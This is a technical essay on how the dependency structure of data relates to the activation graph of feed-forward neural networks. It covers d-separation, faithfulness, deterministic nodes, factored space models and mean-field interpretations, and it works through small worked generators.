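# Feed-forward networks and the dependency structure of their data

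## What a dependency graph says and what a feed-forward network computes

A feed-forward neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the input or from earlier layers, and the last layer outputs a prediction. Nothing flows back to an earlier layer. These networks classify images, estimate risks from medical records and, in the form of transformers, produce text. Dependency graphs come from probabilistic graphical modelling, which statisticians and computer scientists use to describe how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each node stands for a quantity, and a missing arrow between two nodes represents an assumption of independence.

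Dependency graphs become relevant to feed-forward networks when someone tries to interpret a network's internal computation as a description of its data. Data are usually generated from causes to observations. For example, an infection produces a fever and a cough, and an object and a lamp produce an image. A diagnostic network computes in the opposite direction, from the fever and the cough to the infection. Can a one-way computation from observations to conclusions mirror the structure of data generated in the reverse direction?

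The *data graph* contains the variables, observed and hidden, that generated the data. The *activation graph* contains the network's inputs, hidden units and outputs, each treated as a random variable. The network can still predict very well if the two graphs differ. The essay *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) grants that the world's causal graph appears to be sparse and hierarchical, but argues that training models to copy that graph directly works worse than training the usual large dense networks. So the question is mainly what a reader can justifiably conclude about the data from the network's internal variables.

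### Reading independence from a graph

A *random variable* is a quantity with a probability for each value it can take, such as a fair coin that scores 0 or 1 with probability one half each. Two random variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, writes the condition as

$$P(X, Y \mid Z) = P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid Z),$$

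which is the same as $P(X \mid Y, Z) = P(X \mid Z)$. Two thermometers in one room are an example. Their readings rise and fall together, but if their errors are unrelated, then given the true temperature neither reading carries news about the other.

A *directed acyclic graph* is a set of nodes and arrows in which no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. Infection → fever → sweating is an example, but adding an arrow from sweating to infection would create a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it along the arrows.

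Such a graph describes a joint distribution through *factorisation*, a product with one term per variable:

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X_i)),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ are the parents of $X_i$. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* is short. Number the variables so that parents always come before their children. The ordinary chain rule of probability then gives a product in which each variable depends on all earlier ones, and the graph's independencies allow everything except the parents to drop out. For infection, fever and sweating the result is p(infection) p(fever given infection) p(sweating given fever). The saving grows quickly with size. A full table for 20 binary variables needs 1,048,575 free numbers, whereas a graph in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 80.

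Each factor can be a lookup table, a linear formula or a neural network. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes the last case, in which the network takes the values of a variable's parents and returns the parameters of that variable's distribution. A network can therefore compute a single factor of a data graph without any of its hidden units being nodes in that graph. *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* (Webb, Goliński and colleagues, 2018) calls the dependencies among the variables the coarse-grain structure, and the wiring of the networks inside the factors the fine-grain structure. Interpreting hidden units as a description of the data treats fine-grain structure as if it were coarse-grain, which requires a separate argument.

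Three small patterns decide which independencies a graph asserts. The chain and the collider below use Webb and colleagues' examples of a university course.

- In a *chain*, X → Z → Y, the middle variable passes influence along. The coherence of a course affects its difficulty, which affects a student's grade; given the difficulty, coherence has no further bearing on the grade.
- In a *fork*, X ← Z → Y, two variables share a cause. Room temperature and its two thermometers form a fork, and the readings become independent given the temperature.
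- In a *collider*, X → Z ← Y, two variables share an effect. An exam's difficulty and a student's aptitude both influence the result. They start out independent and become dependent given the result, an effect with the name *explaining away*.

*D-separation* extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A set of nodes d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. The set blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. Suppose the exam result decides a scholarship. The empty set d-separates difficulty from aptitude, but the set containing only the scholarship does not, because the scholarship is a descendant of the collider.

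If a distribution factorises over a graph, every d-separation in the graph is a true conditional independence in the distribution, whatever the numbers in the factors. But these independencies do not fix the direction of every arrow. Deleu cites a theorem of Verma and Pearl by which two graphs encode the same independencies exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders (counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them). Infection → fever and fever → infection can therefore describe the same joint distributions, and neither arrow is a causal claim by itself. So a network does not conflict with its data merely because its arrows run from symptom to disease.

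The set of independencies is what matters, and a graph can get it wrong in two ways. It can assert an independence that the data do not have (a *false independence*) or fail to express one that they do have (a *missed independence*). A graph that asserts no false independence is an *I-map* (independence map) of the distribution. For two unrelated coins, a graph with an arrow between them is an I-map, although it misses their independence. If the coins always land alike, a graph with no arrow is not an I-map. A graph with an arrow between every pair of nodes asserts no independencies, so it is an I-map of any distribution over those nodes but gives no information about which independencies hold.

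An I-map is *minimal* if removing any single arrow would make it imply an independence that does not hold. The graph with no arrows is the minimal I-map for the two unrelated coins.

A distribution is *faithful* to a graph if it has no independencies beyond those that the graph asserts; the unrelated coins are faithful to the arrowless graph and unfaithful to the graph with an arrow. Deleu gives a less obvious violation with three normally distributed variables, and a simple case of the same pattern takes two lines of algebra. Let X, E₁ and E₂ be independent standard normal variables, and set

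$$Y = X + E_1, \qquad Z = Y - X + E_2.$$

The graph of these equations has the arrows X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z, and implies no independencies. But X cancels out of Z, leaving Z = E₁ + E₂, so X and Z are independent and the distribution is unfaithful to the graph. The graph is still a minimal I-map, because deleting any arrow would imply a false independence. The collider X → Y ← Z has fewer arrows and represents the distribution's independencies exactly. Minimality is therefore only a local optimum, and a minimal I-map may miss an independence that another graph over the same variables represents.

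By a standard theorem that Deleu cites, the unfaithful distributions form a set of measure zero among those that factorise over a given graph, because their parameters have to cancel exactly. This is a good reason to assume faithfulness for noisy natural data. It is a much weaker reason for neural networks, because a hidden unit is usually an exact function of the units before it, which is itself a measure-zero case.

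### Three meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" is confusing because neighbouring literatures use it for different properties. In causal discovery, which tries to recover graphs from data, it has the meaning just given, that every independence in the distribution appears in the graph. Webb and colleagues study *inverse graphs*, which run from observations back to hidden causes, and they call an inverse graph faithful if it is an I-map. This is the opposite inclusion, that every independence in the graph holds in the distribution. The graph with an arrow between two unrelated coins is faithful in Webb and colleagues' sense but not in the causal discovery sense.

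Research on explaining language models uses "faithfulness" in a sense that doesn't involve graphs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of describing a model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but may be unfaithful. That paper also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that this kind of faithfulness comes in degrees, whereas a graph either is an I-map or is not.

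*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a workable test of whether a model's explanation is faithful. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and tries to predict the model's output on a closely related question. If the explanation is faithful, seeing it should make the predictions more accurate. Passing this test is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning follows the dependencies in the data, because a perfectly faithful explanation could describe a model that gets those dependencies wrong.

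From here on, "faithful" without a qualifier has its causal-discovery meaning.

### The forward pass

A feed-forward network with two hidden layers computes

$$h^{1} = \phi(W^{1}x + b^{1})$$

$$h^{2} = \phi(W^{2}h^{1} + b^{2})$$

$$q(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^{3}h^{2} + b^{3}).$$

Here x is the vector of inputs, training adjusts the matrices W and vectors b, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The entries of h¹ and h² are the *hidden units*, and their values for a particular input are the network's *activations*. The softmax function turns the final scores into probabilities that sum to one. Deeper networks repeat the middle line.

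*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a more general form, in which every hidden variable is a function of its parents and the input, and the order of computation contains no cycles. The variables can be chosen freely, and the extreme choice is to treat the whole network as a single hidden variable. This reproduces the input-output behaviour perfectly but reveals nothing about the network's internal computation.

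A transformer's forward pass fits the general form. The transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and its attention layers let each position in a text draw on other positions, with weights that depend on the text. Each attention layer computes these weights from the previous layer's activations, so the computation still runs from lower layers to higher ones. Shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it, also point forward. The only loop is between passes, when the model generates text and adds each new token (a word or piece of a word) to the input for the next pass.

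### Modelling p(y given x) and modelling p(x, y)

Suppose training fits q(y given x) to pairs (x, y) by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(y given x). Averaged over the true distribution p, that loss splits into

$$\sum_{x} p(x)\Big[\,H\big(p(y \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

H is the entropy, the uncertainty about y that remains once x is given, and no network can reduce it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The loss is lowest when q(y given x) equals p(y given x) for every input that occurs. The input distribution p(x) enters the loss only as a set of weights. It can influence which inputs a network of limited size fits most closely, but the network is not trained to match p(x) and has no output that estimates it.

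At two hypothetical clinics, the probability of influenza is 0.6 for patients with both fever and cough and 0.1 for everyone else. At the walk-in clinic, fever and cough occur independently, each in half of the patients. The referral clinic admits only patients with both symptoms or neither, in equal numbers. A network that outputs these probabilities is optimal at both clinics, even though the inputs are independent at one and identical at the other, so nobody could tell from its predictions which clinic it served. If the network were trained only on data from the referral clinic, the loss would not constrain its output for a patient with a fever but no cough.

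Attempts to write feed-forward networks as graphical models do not derive a distribution over the inputs from the network itself. *A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2017) assigns a random variable to each neuron and a conditional distribution to each neuron outside the input layer, which yields a model of the outputs given the inputs. The graph in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (2020) likewise encodes the distribution of all later layers given the input layer. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) gives a joint distribution for a noisy one-layer network, $y = g(Wx; \epsilon)$, but it specifies the distribution of $x$ separately.

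A model of the joint distribution p(x, y) gives p(y given x), and also p(x), p(x given y) and the probability of one input given another. It can also generate artificial data by sampling each variable after its parents. This resembles a forward pass, which also follows the order of the arrows, but the root variables in a data graph have distributions of their own, whereas the inputs to a predictive network must be supplied.

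Language models look like an exception, and in one respect they are. A single pass models the next token given the preceding ones, and the chain rule multiplies these conditionals into a joint distribution over whole texts:

$$q(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A language model models its input data as a product of next-token probabilities. The graph for this product has an arrow from every token to every later one, so it is an I-map that implies no conditional independences. It also contains no hidden causes, so whatever the model has learned about the causes behind a text must lie in its activations.

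### Measuring dependence

Independence is a yes-or-no property, and real variables are seldom perfectly independent. *Multi-information*, also known as total correlation, measures the departure:

$$T(X_1, \ldots, X_n) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(x_1, \ldots, x_n)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i} p(x_i)\Big) = \sum_{i} H(X_i) - H(X_1, \ldots, X_n).$$

Multi-information is the divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the variables' separate distributions, and it is zero only if the variables are mutually independent. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to describe the variables separately rather than jointly. The two symptoms have a multi-information of zero at the walk-in clinic and one bit at the referral clinic.

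For two variables, multi-information equals mutual information. For more than two, it can detect dependence that pairwise checks miss. Suppose two variables are the results of fair coin tosses and a third is 1 exactly when the two results differ. Every pair of these variables is independent, but the multi-information is one bit because any two determine the third.

Independence given some variable C can be measured the same way, by computing the divergence within each value of C and averaging over those values. In finite samples, the raw estimate tends to be above zero even for independent variables, because observed joint frequencies almost never exactly equal the product of the individual frequencies. The measure also gives only the amount of dependence, not the graph that produced it.

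### Two small generators

Both of the following generators have binary variables and a known data graph.

**Generator 1** is a fork, X₁ ← C → X₂. C is a hidden fair coin. The observed signals X₁ and X₂ each equal C with probability 0.9, independently given C.

| X₁ | X₂ | Probability with C = 0 | Probability with C = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
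| 1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 |

**Generator 2** is a collider, A → X ← B. The hidden causes A and B are independent, and each is present with probability 0.1. The observation X is 1 if at least one of them is present. Combinations omitted from the table have probability zero.

| A | B | X | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
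| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

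## Working out the graph that a network's activations form

The activation graph of a trained network has a node for each input, hidden unit and output, and an arrow for each nonzero weight, running from the lower node to the higher one. The biases get no nodes because they stay the same from one input to the next. Each node above the inputs also has a distribution given its parents. For a hidden unit, that distribution puts probability one on the value the unit computes. The output node is a draw from the predicted distribution q(y given x), so it is the only node above the inputs with randomness of its own.

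A very small network is enough for Generator 1. Let one hidden unit compute s = X₁ + X₂, and let the output be

$$q(C = 1 \mid s) = \sigma\big(4.39\,(s - 1)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

The output is 0.012, 0.5 or 0.988 for s = 0, 1 or 2. These are the true probabilities of C = 1 given the two signals, so no predictor that uses only the signals can do better. If Ĉ is a draw from the output, the activation graph has the arrows X₁ → s, X₂ → s and s → Ĉ.

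A network with shortcut connections has more than one activation graph, depending on which numbers get nodes. If the nodes hold the running total after each layer (what the layer computed plus what the shortcut carried past it), each total depends only on the one before. If they hold each layer's separate contribution, each contribution can have arrows from all the earlier ones.

### What the graph asserts

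D-separation gives three families of independencies for a plain layered network.

| Assertion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The inputs are independent of each other, since they are roots with no arrows between them | Generator 1 refutes it |
| Units in one layer are independent of each other given the layer below | Trivial, since the layer below fixes all of them |
| Given a hidden layer, everything above it is independent of everything below it, so the layers form a Markov chain | Trivial for hidden units, true by construction for a draw from the output, and an open question for the real label |

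Only the claim that the inputs are independent fails outright. Each signal in Generator 1 is 1 half of the time, so the literal graph implies P(X₁ = X₂ = 1) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas the probability under the generator is 0.41. The multi-information between the signals is 0.32 bits, but the graph implies zero. The network's predictions of C are still optimal. The error also affects the hidden units, because the graph implies that any two with no input in common are independent. In an image network, two first-layer units may receive separate patches, but their activations will usually be correlated, since neighbouring patches tend to show the same object under the same light.

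There are two easy ways to remove the false independence between inputs. One is to draw an arrow between every pair of inputs, and the other is to let the graph describe only the distribution of the higher nodes given the inputs, as *A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* does. *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Li, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking the inputs' distribution from the training sample, which amounts to the first repair. With either repair, the graph doesn't show how the inputs depend on one another.

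The trivial assertions are true because a constant is independent of everything. Two hidden units with identical weights have equal activations on every input, yet they count as independent given the layer below. So the independence of units within a layer is not evidence that they respond to different features of the data.

If the real C replaces the draw Ĉ, the Markov chain assertion means that s retains everything the signals reveal about C. This is true in Generator 1 because the two signals are equally reliable, so C is at even odds when they disagree. If the second signal were right only 80% of the time, C = 1 would have probability 0.69 after X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, but 0.31 after X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1. Both cases have s = 1, so any network that receives the signals only through s must make the same prediction for both. The assertion would then be false of the data, and one could detect this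 by checking whether adding the inputs to the hidden layer improves a prediction of the label.

### Why determinism breaks faithfulness

Adding the hidden unit s to the data graph gives C → X₁, C → X₂, X₁ → s and X₂ → s. Given s and X₁, the value of X₂ is fixed at s − X₁, so it is independent of C. But an arrow runs from C to X₂, and d-separation never separates two nodes that share an arrow, so the distribution is unfaithful to the graph.

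Redrawing the arrows cannot fix this. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, trace the problem to a rule called the intersection axiom:

$$A \perp B \mid D \;\;\text{and}\;\; A \perp D \mid B \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \perp (B, D).$$

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", and every statement in the axiom may also condition on the same additional variables. D-separation obeys the axiom in every directed acyclic graph. A probability distribution is guaranteed to obey it only if every combination of values has positive probability, and a deterministic function gives some combinations zero probability.

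In Generator 1, C is independent of X₂ given X₁ and s, and independent of s given X₁ and X₂. If a directed acyclic graph were faithful to these four variables, the axiom would make C independent of X₂ and s together, given X₁. But when X₁ = 1, the probability that C = 1 is 0.988 if X₂ = 1 and 0.5 if X₂ = 0, so no such graph exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that is structured like a network. Y is the mean of a vector X, and Z is Y plus independent noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and also independent of Y given X, yet it depends on X and Y together. The same argument applies when X is a network's inputs, Y is a hidden layer and Z is a draw from the output, as long as all of the input's influence on the output passes through that layer. The usual case for assuming faithfulness is weaker when some variables are exact functions of others, as discussed in the previous section.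 For activations the assumption is false, so a causal discovery method that searches for a faithful graph over a network's inputs, hidden units and outputs is searching for a graph that doesn't exist.

### Separation rules for deterministic nodes

Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published an extension of d-separation to deterministic nodes in 1990, called *D-separation*, with a capital D. They had already summarized it in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989). The new criterion keeps the rules of d-separation and adds that a set Z also blocks a path if it functionally determines any node on the path.

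The nodes that Z determines can be found by starting with Z and repeatedly adding each deterministic node whose parents are all in the set, until nothing changes. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, uses the same recursion in a separation rule for systems of equations that may contain feedback. In a feed-forward network, if Z is the set of inputs, the recursion adds the hidden layers one at a time in the order of the forward pass. Two units in the second hidden layer share parents in the first, so the inputs do not d-separate them. The inputs do D-separate them, which is correct because both units are constants once the inputs are known.

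Pearl and colleagues state a theorem that D-separation finds every independence that follows from the graph's defining independencies together with the knowledge of which nodes are functions of their parents. It still misses the independence of C and X₂ given s and X₁, because X₂ is a noisy copy of its parent C and is determined only by subtracting X₁ from s. If the hidden unit instead computed whether at least one signal is 1, then s = 1 and X₁ = 1 would not determine X₂, and C would still depend on it. The arrows and the deterministic node are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those could distinguish them. *Error AMP Chain Graphs* (2013) counts a node as determined whenever it is any function of the conditioning set. That definition covers the subtraction, but applying it requires knowing what the units compute.

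Factored space models do not use a graph. The sample space is a Cartesian product of *factors*, which act as independent sources of randomness, and every variable is a function of them. The factors of Generator 1 are the coin C and two error variables, N₁ and N₂, each of which is 1 when its signal is wrong. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X₁ has the history {C, N₁} and X₂ has the history {C, N₂}. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories do not overlap, so X₁ and X₂ are not structurally independent, because both histories contain C.

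Conditioning on an event can make factors dependent. If two coins are known to have landed alike, the value of the first determines the value of the second. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a variable's history given an event as the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within the event and that the event does not connect to the remaining factors. For the first of the two matching coins, that set contains both coins. This definition accounts for explaining away, and it covers determinism without a special clause. Given s and X₁, the signal X₂ is constant, so its history is empty and cannot overlap with the history of C, which makes X₂ and C structurally independent.

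Their main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given it under every distribution that keeps the factors independent. Structural independence therefore excludes independences that hold only for particular probabilities. In Generator 1, for example, C is also independent of X₁ given s alone, but only because the signals are equally reliable. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the independence disappears, so it isn't structural.

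Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation fails even on their averaging example, a claim that looks too strong. In Pearl and colleagues' definition, the rule about determined nodes applies to the whole path, including its ends, and Mooij's version mentions the ends explicitly. The mean Y is a determined node at the end of the path from Y to Z, so X does D-separate Y and Z. The subtraction in Generator 1 is a better example of what D-separation misses. A more practical difficulty is that one must know the factors before using a factored space model. One can write them down for a toy generator, but for photographs or medical records the independent sources of randomness are largely what the investigator hoped to discover. The theory also covers only finite sample spaces. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an interest in applying it to neural network interpretability but do not develop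 the idea.

### Reading the units as random variables

Another response to determinism is to treat each activation as a summary of a random variable that the network never samples. The graph's assertions then have some content, although they describe a stochastic model that the actual network at best approximates. (Attribution methods put the arrows to a different use, as a causal model of the network itself.)

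*A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* starts from a stochastic belief network, in which a sigmoid unit becomes a variable that is either on or off. The probability that it is on is σ applied to the weighted sum of its parents' values, and the activation stands for the variable's mean. For the first hidden layer this is exact, because the parents are the observed inputs. Higher up, the exact calculation would average over all the on-off patterns of the layers below, and a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The forward pass puts the means in place of the values:

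$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z)\,p(z \mid x) \;\approx\; p\big(y \mid \bar{z}(x)\big), \qquad \bar{z}(x) = \sum_{z} z\,p(z \mid x).$$

With several hidden layers, it repeats the substitution at each one. In *Generative learning for deep networks*, Flach, Shekhovtsov and Fikar (2017) reach the same result from a Taylor expansion around the mean. The first-order term averages to zero, and the forward pass keeps the constant term but drops all higher-order terms.

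In the belief network, the units of a layer are independent given the sampled values of the layer below, and this is no longer trivial. Given only the input, units in the second hidden layer are generally dependent because they share random parents. Flach and colleagues point out that the units of a layer are also generally dependent given the layer above it.

The 2017 paper on the belief-network connection also reports that stochastic networks of this kind, trained to classify small photographs and to pick out horses in pictures, performed better than the corresponding feed-forward networks and generalised much better. This is a reason to take the stochastic network seriously as a model, but it is also evidence that the two kinds of network behave differently, which weakens the case for interpreting an ordinary trained network as if it were the belief network.

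*A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* covers more kinds of unit. A chain graph can contain undirected links as well as arrows, but the standard construction puts no links within a layer, so for a plain layered network it asserts the same independencies as the belief network. What differs is the choice of distribution at each node:

- a variable with two values gives a sigmoid or tanh activation;
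- a variable over several labels gives softmax;
- a normal variable with its negative values replaced by zero gives an approximation to the rectifier, the function that does the same to a unit's input.

An activation represents its node's expected value or, for softmax, a vector of label probabilities. The factorisation is exact, but the forward pass is approximate, for the same reason as before. The paper calls the approximation coarse and says it is accurate only when the weights are small or the function is close to linear. Training does not guarantee either condition. Some architectures also need more than one node for some units. A block with a shortcut, for example, corresponds to a graph with a duplicate layer that has the same weights as the original. The paper also mentions the deterministic reading but sets it aside as an "atypical degenerate regime".

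Li and colleagues look for a probabilistic model that the forward pass computes exactly. They begin with a belief network that has the same shape as the neural network and change it in two steps.

1. Wherever a node has several children, make a separate copy for each child, along with copies of all the node's ancestors. The copies have the same weights but take their values independently, except for the inputs, which are observed. The result is a tree for each output.
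2. Replace every node below the outputs with L copies, again with their ancestors, and divide the weights by L. Each node now receives an average over L copies of each parent.

As L grows, the average converges to the parent's mean. In the limit, the probability that a node is on given the input equals the activation of the corresponding sigmoid unit. An activation represents the fraction of infinitely many copies that are on. The gradient of the tree's log-likelihood also matches the gradient of the network's cross-entropy loss, so the tree and the network agree in training as well as in prediction.

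The tree is a Markov network, so its links have no direction and influence can run both up and down them. Flach and colleagues show that in an undirected layered network, the layers above normally make the units of a layer dependent on one another, even when the layer below is known. Dividing the weights by L removes this dependence, because the influence of a child on any single copy of its parent shrinks to zero.

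The tree is too large to build, because the number of copies multiplies by L with each layer down from the output. Li and colleagues instead use it to guide a sampling method with a finite L, and report that fine-tuning trained networks with this method improved the calibration of their probabilities. The copying is a drawback for interpretation, because it means the forward pass is exact for a model in which no two outputs share a hidden cause. Two outputs that shared a hidden unit in the original network now belong to separate trees and are independent given the inputs.

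### How passing on means loses a correlation

In one example of a belief network, a first-layer unit z is on with probability 0.5 for a particular input. Two second-layer units, u and v, each have the same value as z with probability 0.9. They are logistic units, with P(u = 1 given z) = σ(4.39z − 2.20) and likewise for v. The joint probabilities of u and v are those of Generator 1, with z in place of C, so both are on with probability 0.41. The output y is on with probability σ(10(u + v) − 15), which is close to one if both units are on and close to zero otherwise.

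Averaging over the possible values of u and v gives P(y = 1) = 0.408. The forward pass computes z̄ = 0.5, then ū = σ(0) = 0.5 and v̄ = 0.5, and finally an output of σ(10 − 15) = 0.007. The means of z, u and v are all correct, but the output is too low by a factor of about 60.

Changing how v depends on z leaves the means alone and changes the right answer:

| How v behaves | P(u = v = 1) | Exact P(y = 1) |
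|---|---|---|
| Copies z with probability 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.408 |
| Ignores z and is on half of the time | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| Takes the opposite of z with probability 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.095 |

The forward pass gives 0.007 in all three cases because the output unit receives the same pair of numbers each time. In the table, the drop from 0.408 to 0.252 comes only from removing the correlation between u and v. The further drop to 0.007 comes from ignoring the variation in each unit, since an output unit that responds only when both are fully on barely responds when both are 0.5.

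The next terms of the Taylor expansion show where the correlation would have entered. For a smooth function f of the two units,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(u, v)] \approx f(\bar{u}, \bar{v}) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{uu}\mathrm{Var}(u) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{vv}\mathrm{Var}(v) + f_{uv}\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, v),$$

where the subscripts on f denote second derivatives at the means. The covariance has a coefficient of zero if f is linear, which is why the chain-graph paper expects the forward pass to be accurate in linear regions. With f = uv the formula is exact: the means contribute 0.25 and the covariance the missing 0.16.

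This loss concerns the uncertainty that remains after the network has received a particular input. Correlations across inputs survive because the forward pass runs separately on each example, so two hidden units can still rise and fall together over a dataset, to a degree determined by their weights. A trained network also does not have to output 0.007. It can learn another unit whose activation is about 0.41 for this input and pass that number on. The new unit then represents the joint behaviour of u and v, and someone who inspected only the activations of u and v would find that each is one half, with no sign of how the variables behind them are related.

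## Comparing the network's graph with the graph that produced the data

If the graph of a diagnostic network labels the output node with the disease it estimates and omits the hidden units, it is the data graph with its arrows reversed. Reversing the arrows preserves the conditional independencies of a chain, but it turns a fork into a collider and a collider into a fork.

| Data graph | Reversed graph | Surviving independence | Missed independence | False independence |
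|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | X ← Z ← Y | X and Y given Z | None | None |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | X → Z ← Y | None | X and Y given Z | X and Y |
| Collider, X → Z ← Y | X ← Z → Y | None | X and Y | X and Y given Z |

For infection → fever → sweating, the reversed graph gives the product p(sweating) p(fever given sweating) p(infection given fever), which equals the original joint distribution. A network could work back along this chain one step at a time and lose nothing. Reversing the arrows of a fork or a collider removes its only independence and adds a false one. Adding an arrow between X and Y removes the false independence, but then every pair of nodes has an arrow and the graph implies no independencies. Webb and colleagues point out that an inverse graph cannot in general reproduce all the independencies of the original.

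They also give a tree in which the error is less obvious. A causes B and C, B causes the observation D, and C causes the observation E. Reversing every arrow gives D → B → A ← C ← E, which implies that B and C are independent, although they share a cause. Suppose A is a fair coin and every other variable copies its parent with probability 0.9. A network with the reversed connections predicts B from D alone, so it gives B = 1 a probability of 0.9 whenever D = 1. If E = 0, the correct probability is 0.744, because E = 0 makes C = 1 less likely, and therefore A = 1 and B = 1 as well. Here the false independence makes the prediction of a single variable wrong. Adding an arrow between the branches fixes this, and there are algorithms for finding such arrows.

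### The estimate of a cause and the cause itself

The small network for Generator 1 is a reversed fork. Its output, an estimate of C, is 0.988 when two signals are on, 0.5 when one is on and 0.012 when none are on. Conditioning on this estimate has a different effect from conditioning on C itself.

The signals are independent given C, but not given the estimate. When the estimate is 0.5, exactly one signal is on, so each signal determines the other and they share one bit. The other two estimates fix both signals, so no dependence remains. Since the signals disagree 18% of the time, their average dependence given the estimate is 0.18 bits. Without conditioning it is 0.32 bits, so conditioning on the estimate removes less than half of the dependence.

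So given the estimate, the signals are independent of C but not of each other. A natural test of whether a hidden unit represents a cause is to check whether the inputs become independent of each other once the unit's activation is known. A unit that held the exact probability of C would fail that test.

If Ĉ is drawn at random from the network's output, so that it is 1 with exactly the estimated probability, then X₁, X₂ and Ĉ have the same joint distribution as X₁, X₂ and C, because both distributions equal p(x₁, x₂) p(c given x₁, x₂). The signals are therefore independent given Ĉ, as they are given C. Independence fails for the output itself because it replaces a variable that is either 0 or 1 with a number that summarises the evidence about it.

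A small change in the generator can also change the outcome. If one signal were less reliable than the other, the four patterns of signals would give four different estimates. Each estimate would then determine both signals, so the signals would be trivially independent given the estimate.

With more signals, the estimate becomes a better substitute for C. Let n signals each equal C with probability 0.9, independently given C, and let k of them be on. The estimate is

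$$P(C = 1 \mid k) = \sigma\big(2.20\,(2k - n)\big).$$

Knowing the estimate means knowing k, and every arrangement of k active signals among the n is equally likely. Unless the signals are all alike, the correlation between any two of them given the estimate is therefore

$$\frac{\dfrac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)} - \dfrac{k^2}{n^2}}{\dfrac{k}{n}\Big(1 - \dfrac{k}{n}\Big)} = -\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The next table compares this correlation with the multi-information of all the signals together.

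| Signals | Correlation of two signals given the estimate | Multi-information, no conditioning (bits) | Average multi-information given the estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 4.31 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 52.1 | 2.9 |

As the number of signals grows, any two of them soon become almost independent. The dependence among all of them grows slowly, because the count and n − 1 of the signals determine the last one. But as a share of the original dependence, it falls from 56% to 23% and then to about 6%. The estimate also gets closer to C. The best guess is wrong 10% of the time with two signals and 0.09% of the time with ten.

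The difference may matter even for an image with thousands of pixels. It would be negligible if the pixels were separate pieces of evidence, but neighbouring pixels usually share lighting, texture and noise as well as the object, so an image may contain far fewer independent signals about a cause than it has pixels.

### Explaining away in numbers

In Generator 2, either of two rare causes is enough to produce X = 1, which has probability 0.19. Given X = 1, each cause has probability 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. A network with a factorised output gives these two probabilities, and its implied joint prediction is their product.

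| A | B | True probability given X = 1 | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.224 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.277 |

The product assigns a probability of 0.224 to "neither", which is impossible, and makes "both" about five times too likely. In the true distribution, learning that B is present lowers the probability of A from 0.526 to its base rate of 0.1, while learning that B is absent raises it to 1. The product leaves it at 0.526 in both cases. The divergence between the two columns is 0.75 bits when X = 1 and zero when X = 0, which averages to 0.14 bits per observation.

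How much this matters depends on the question. The factorised output gives the right answer about A alone, but it gives a probability of 0.776 that at least one cause is present, when the correct probability is 1.

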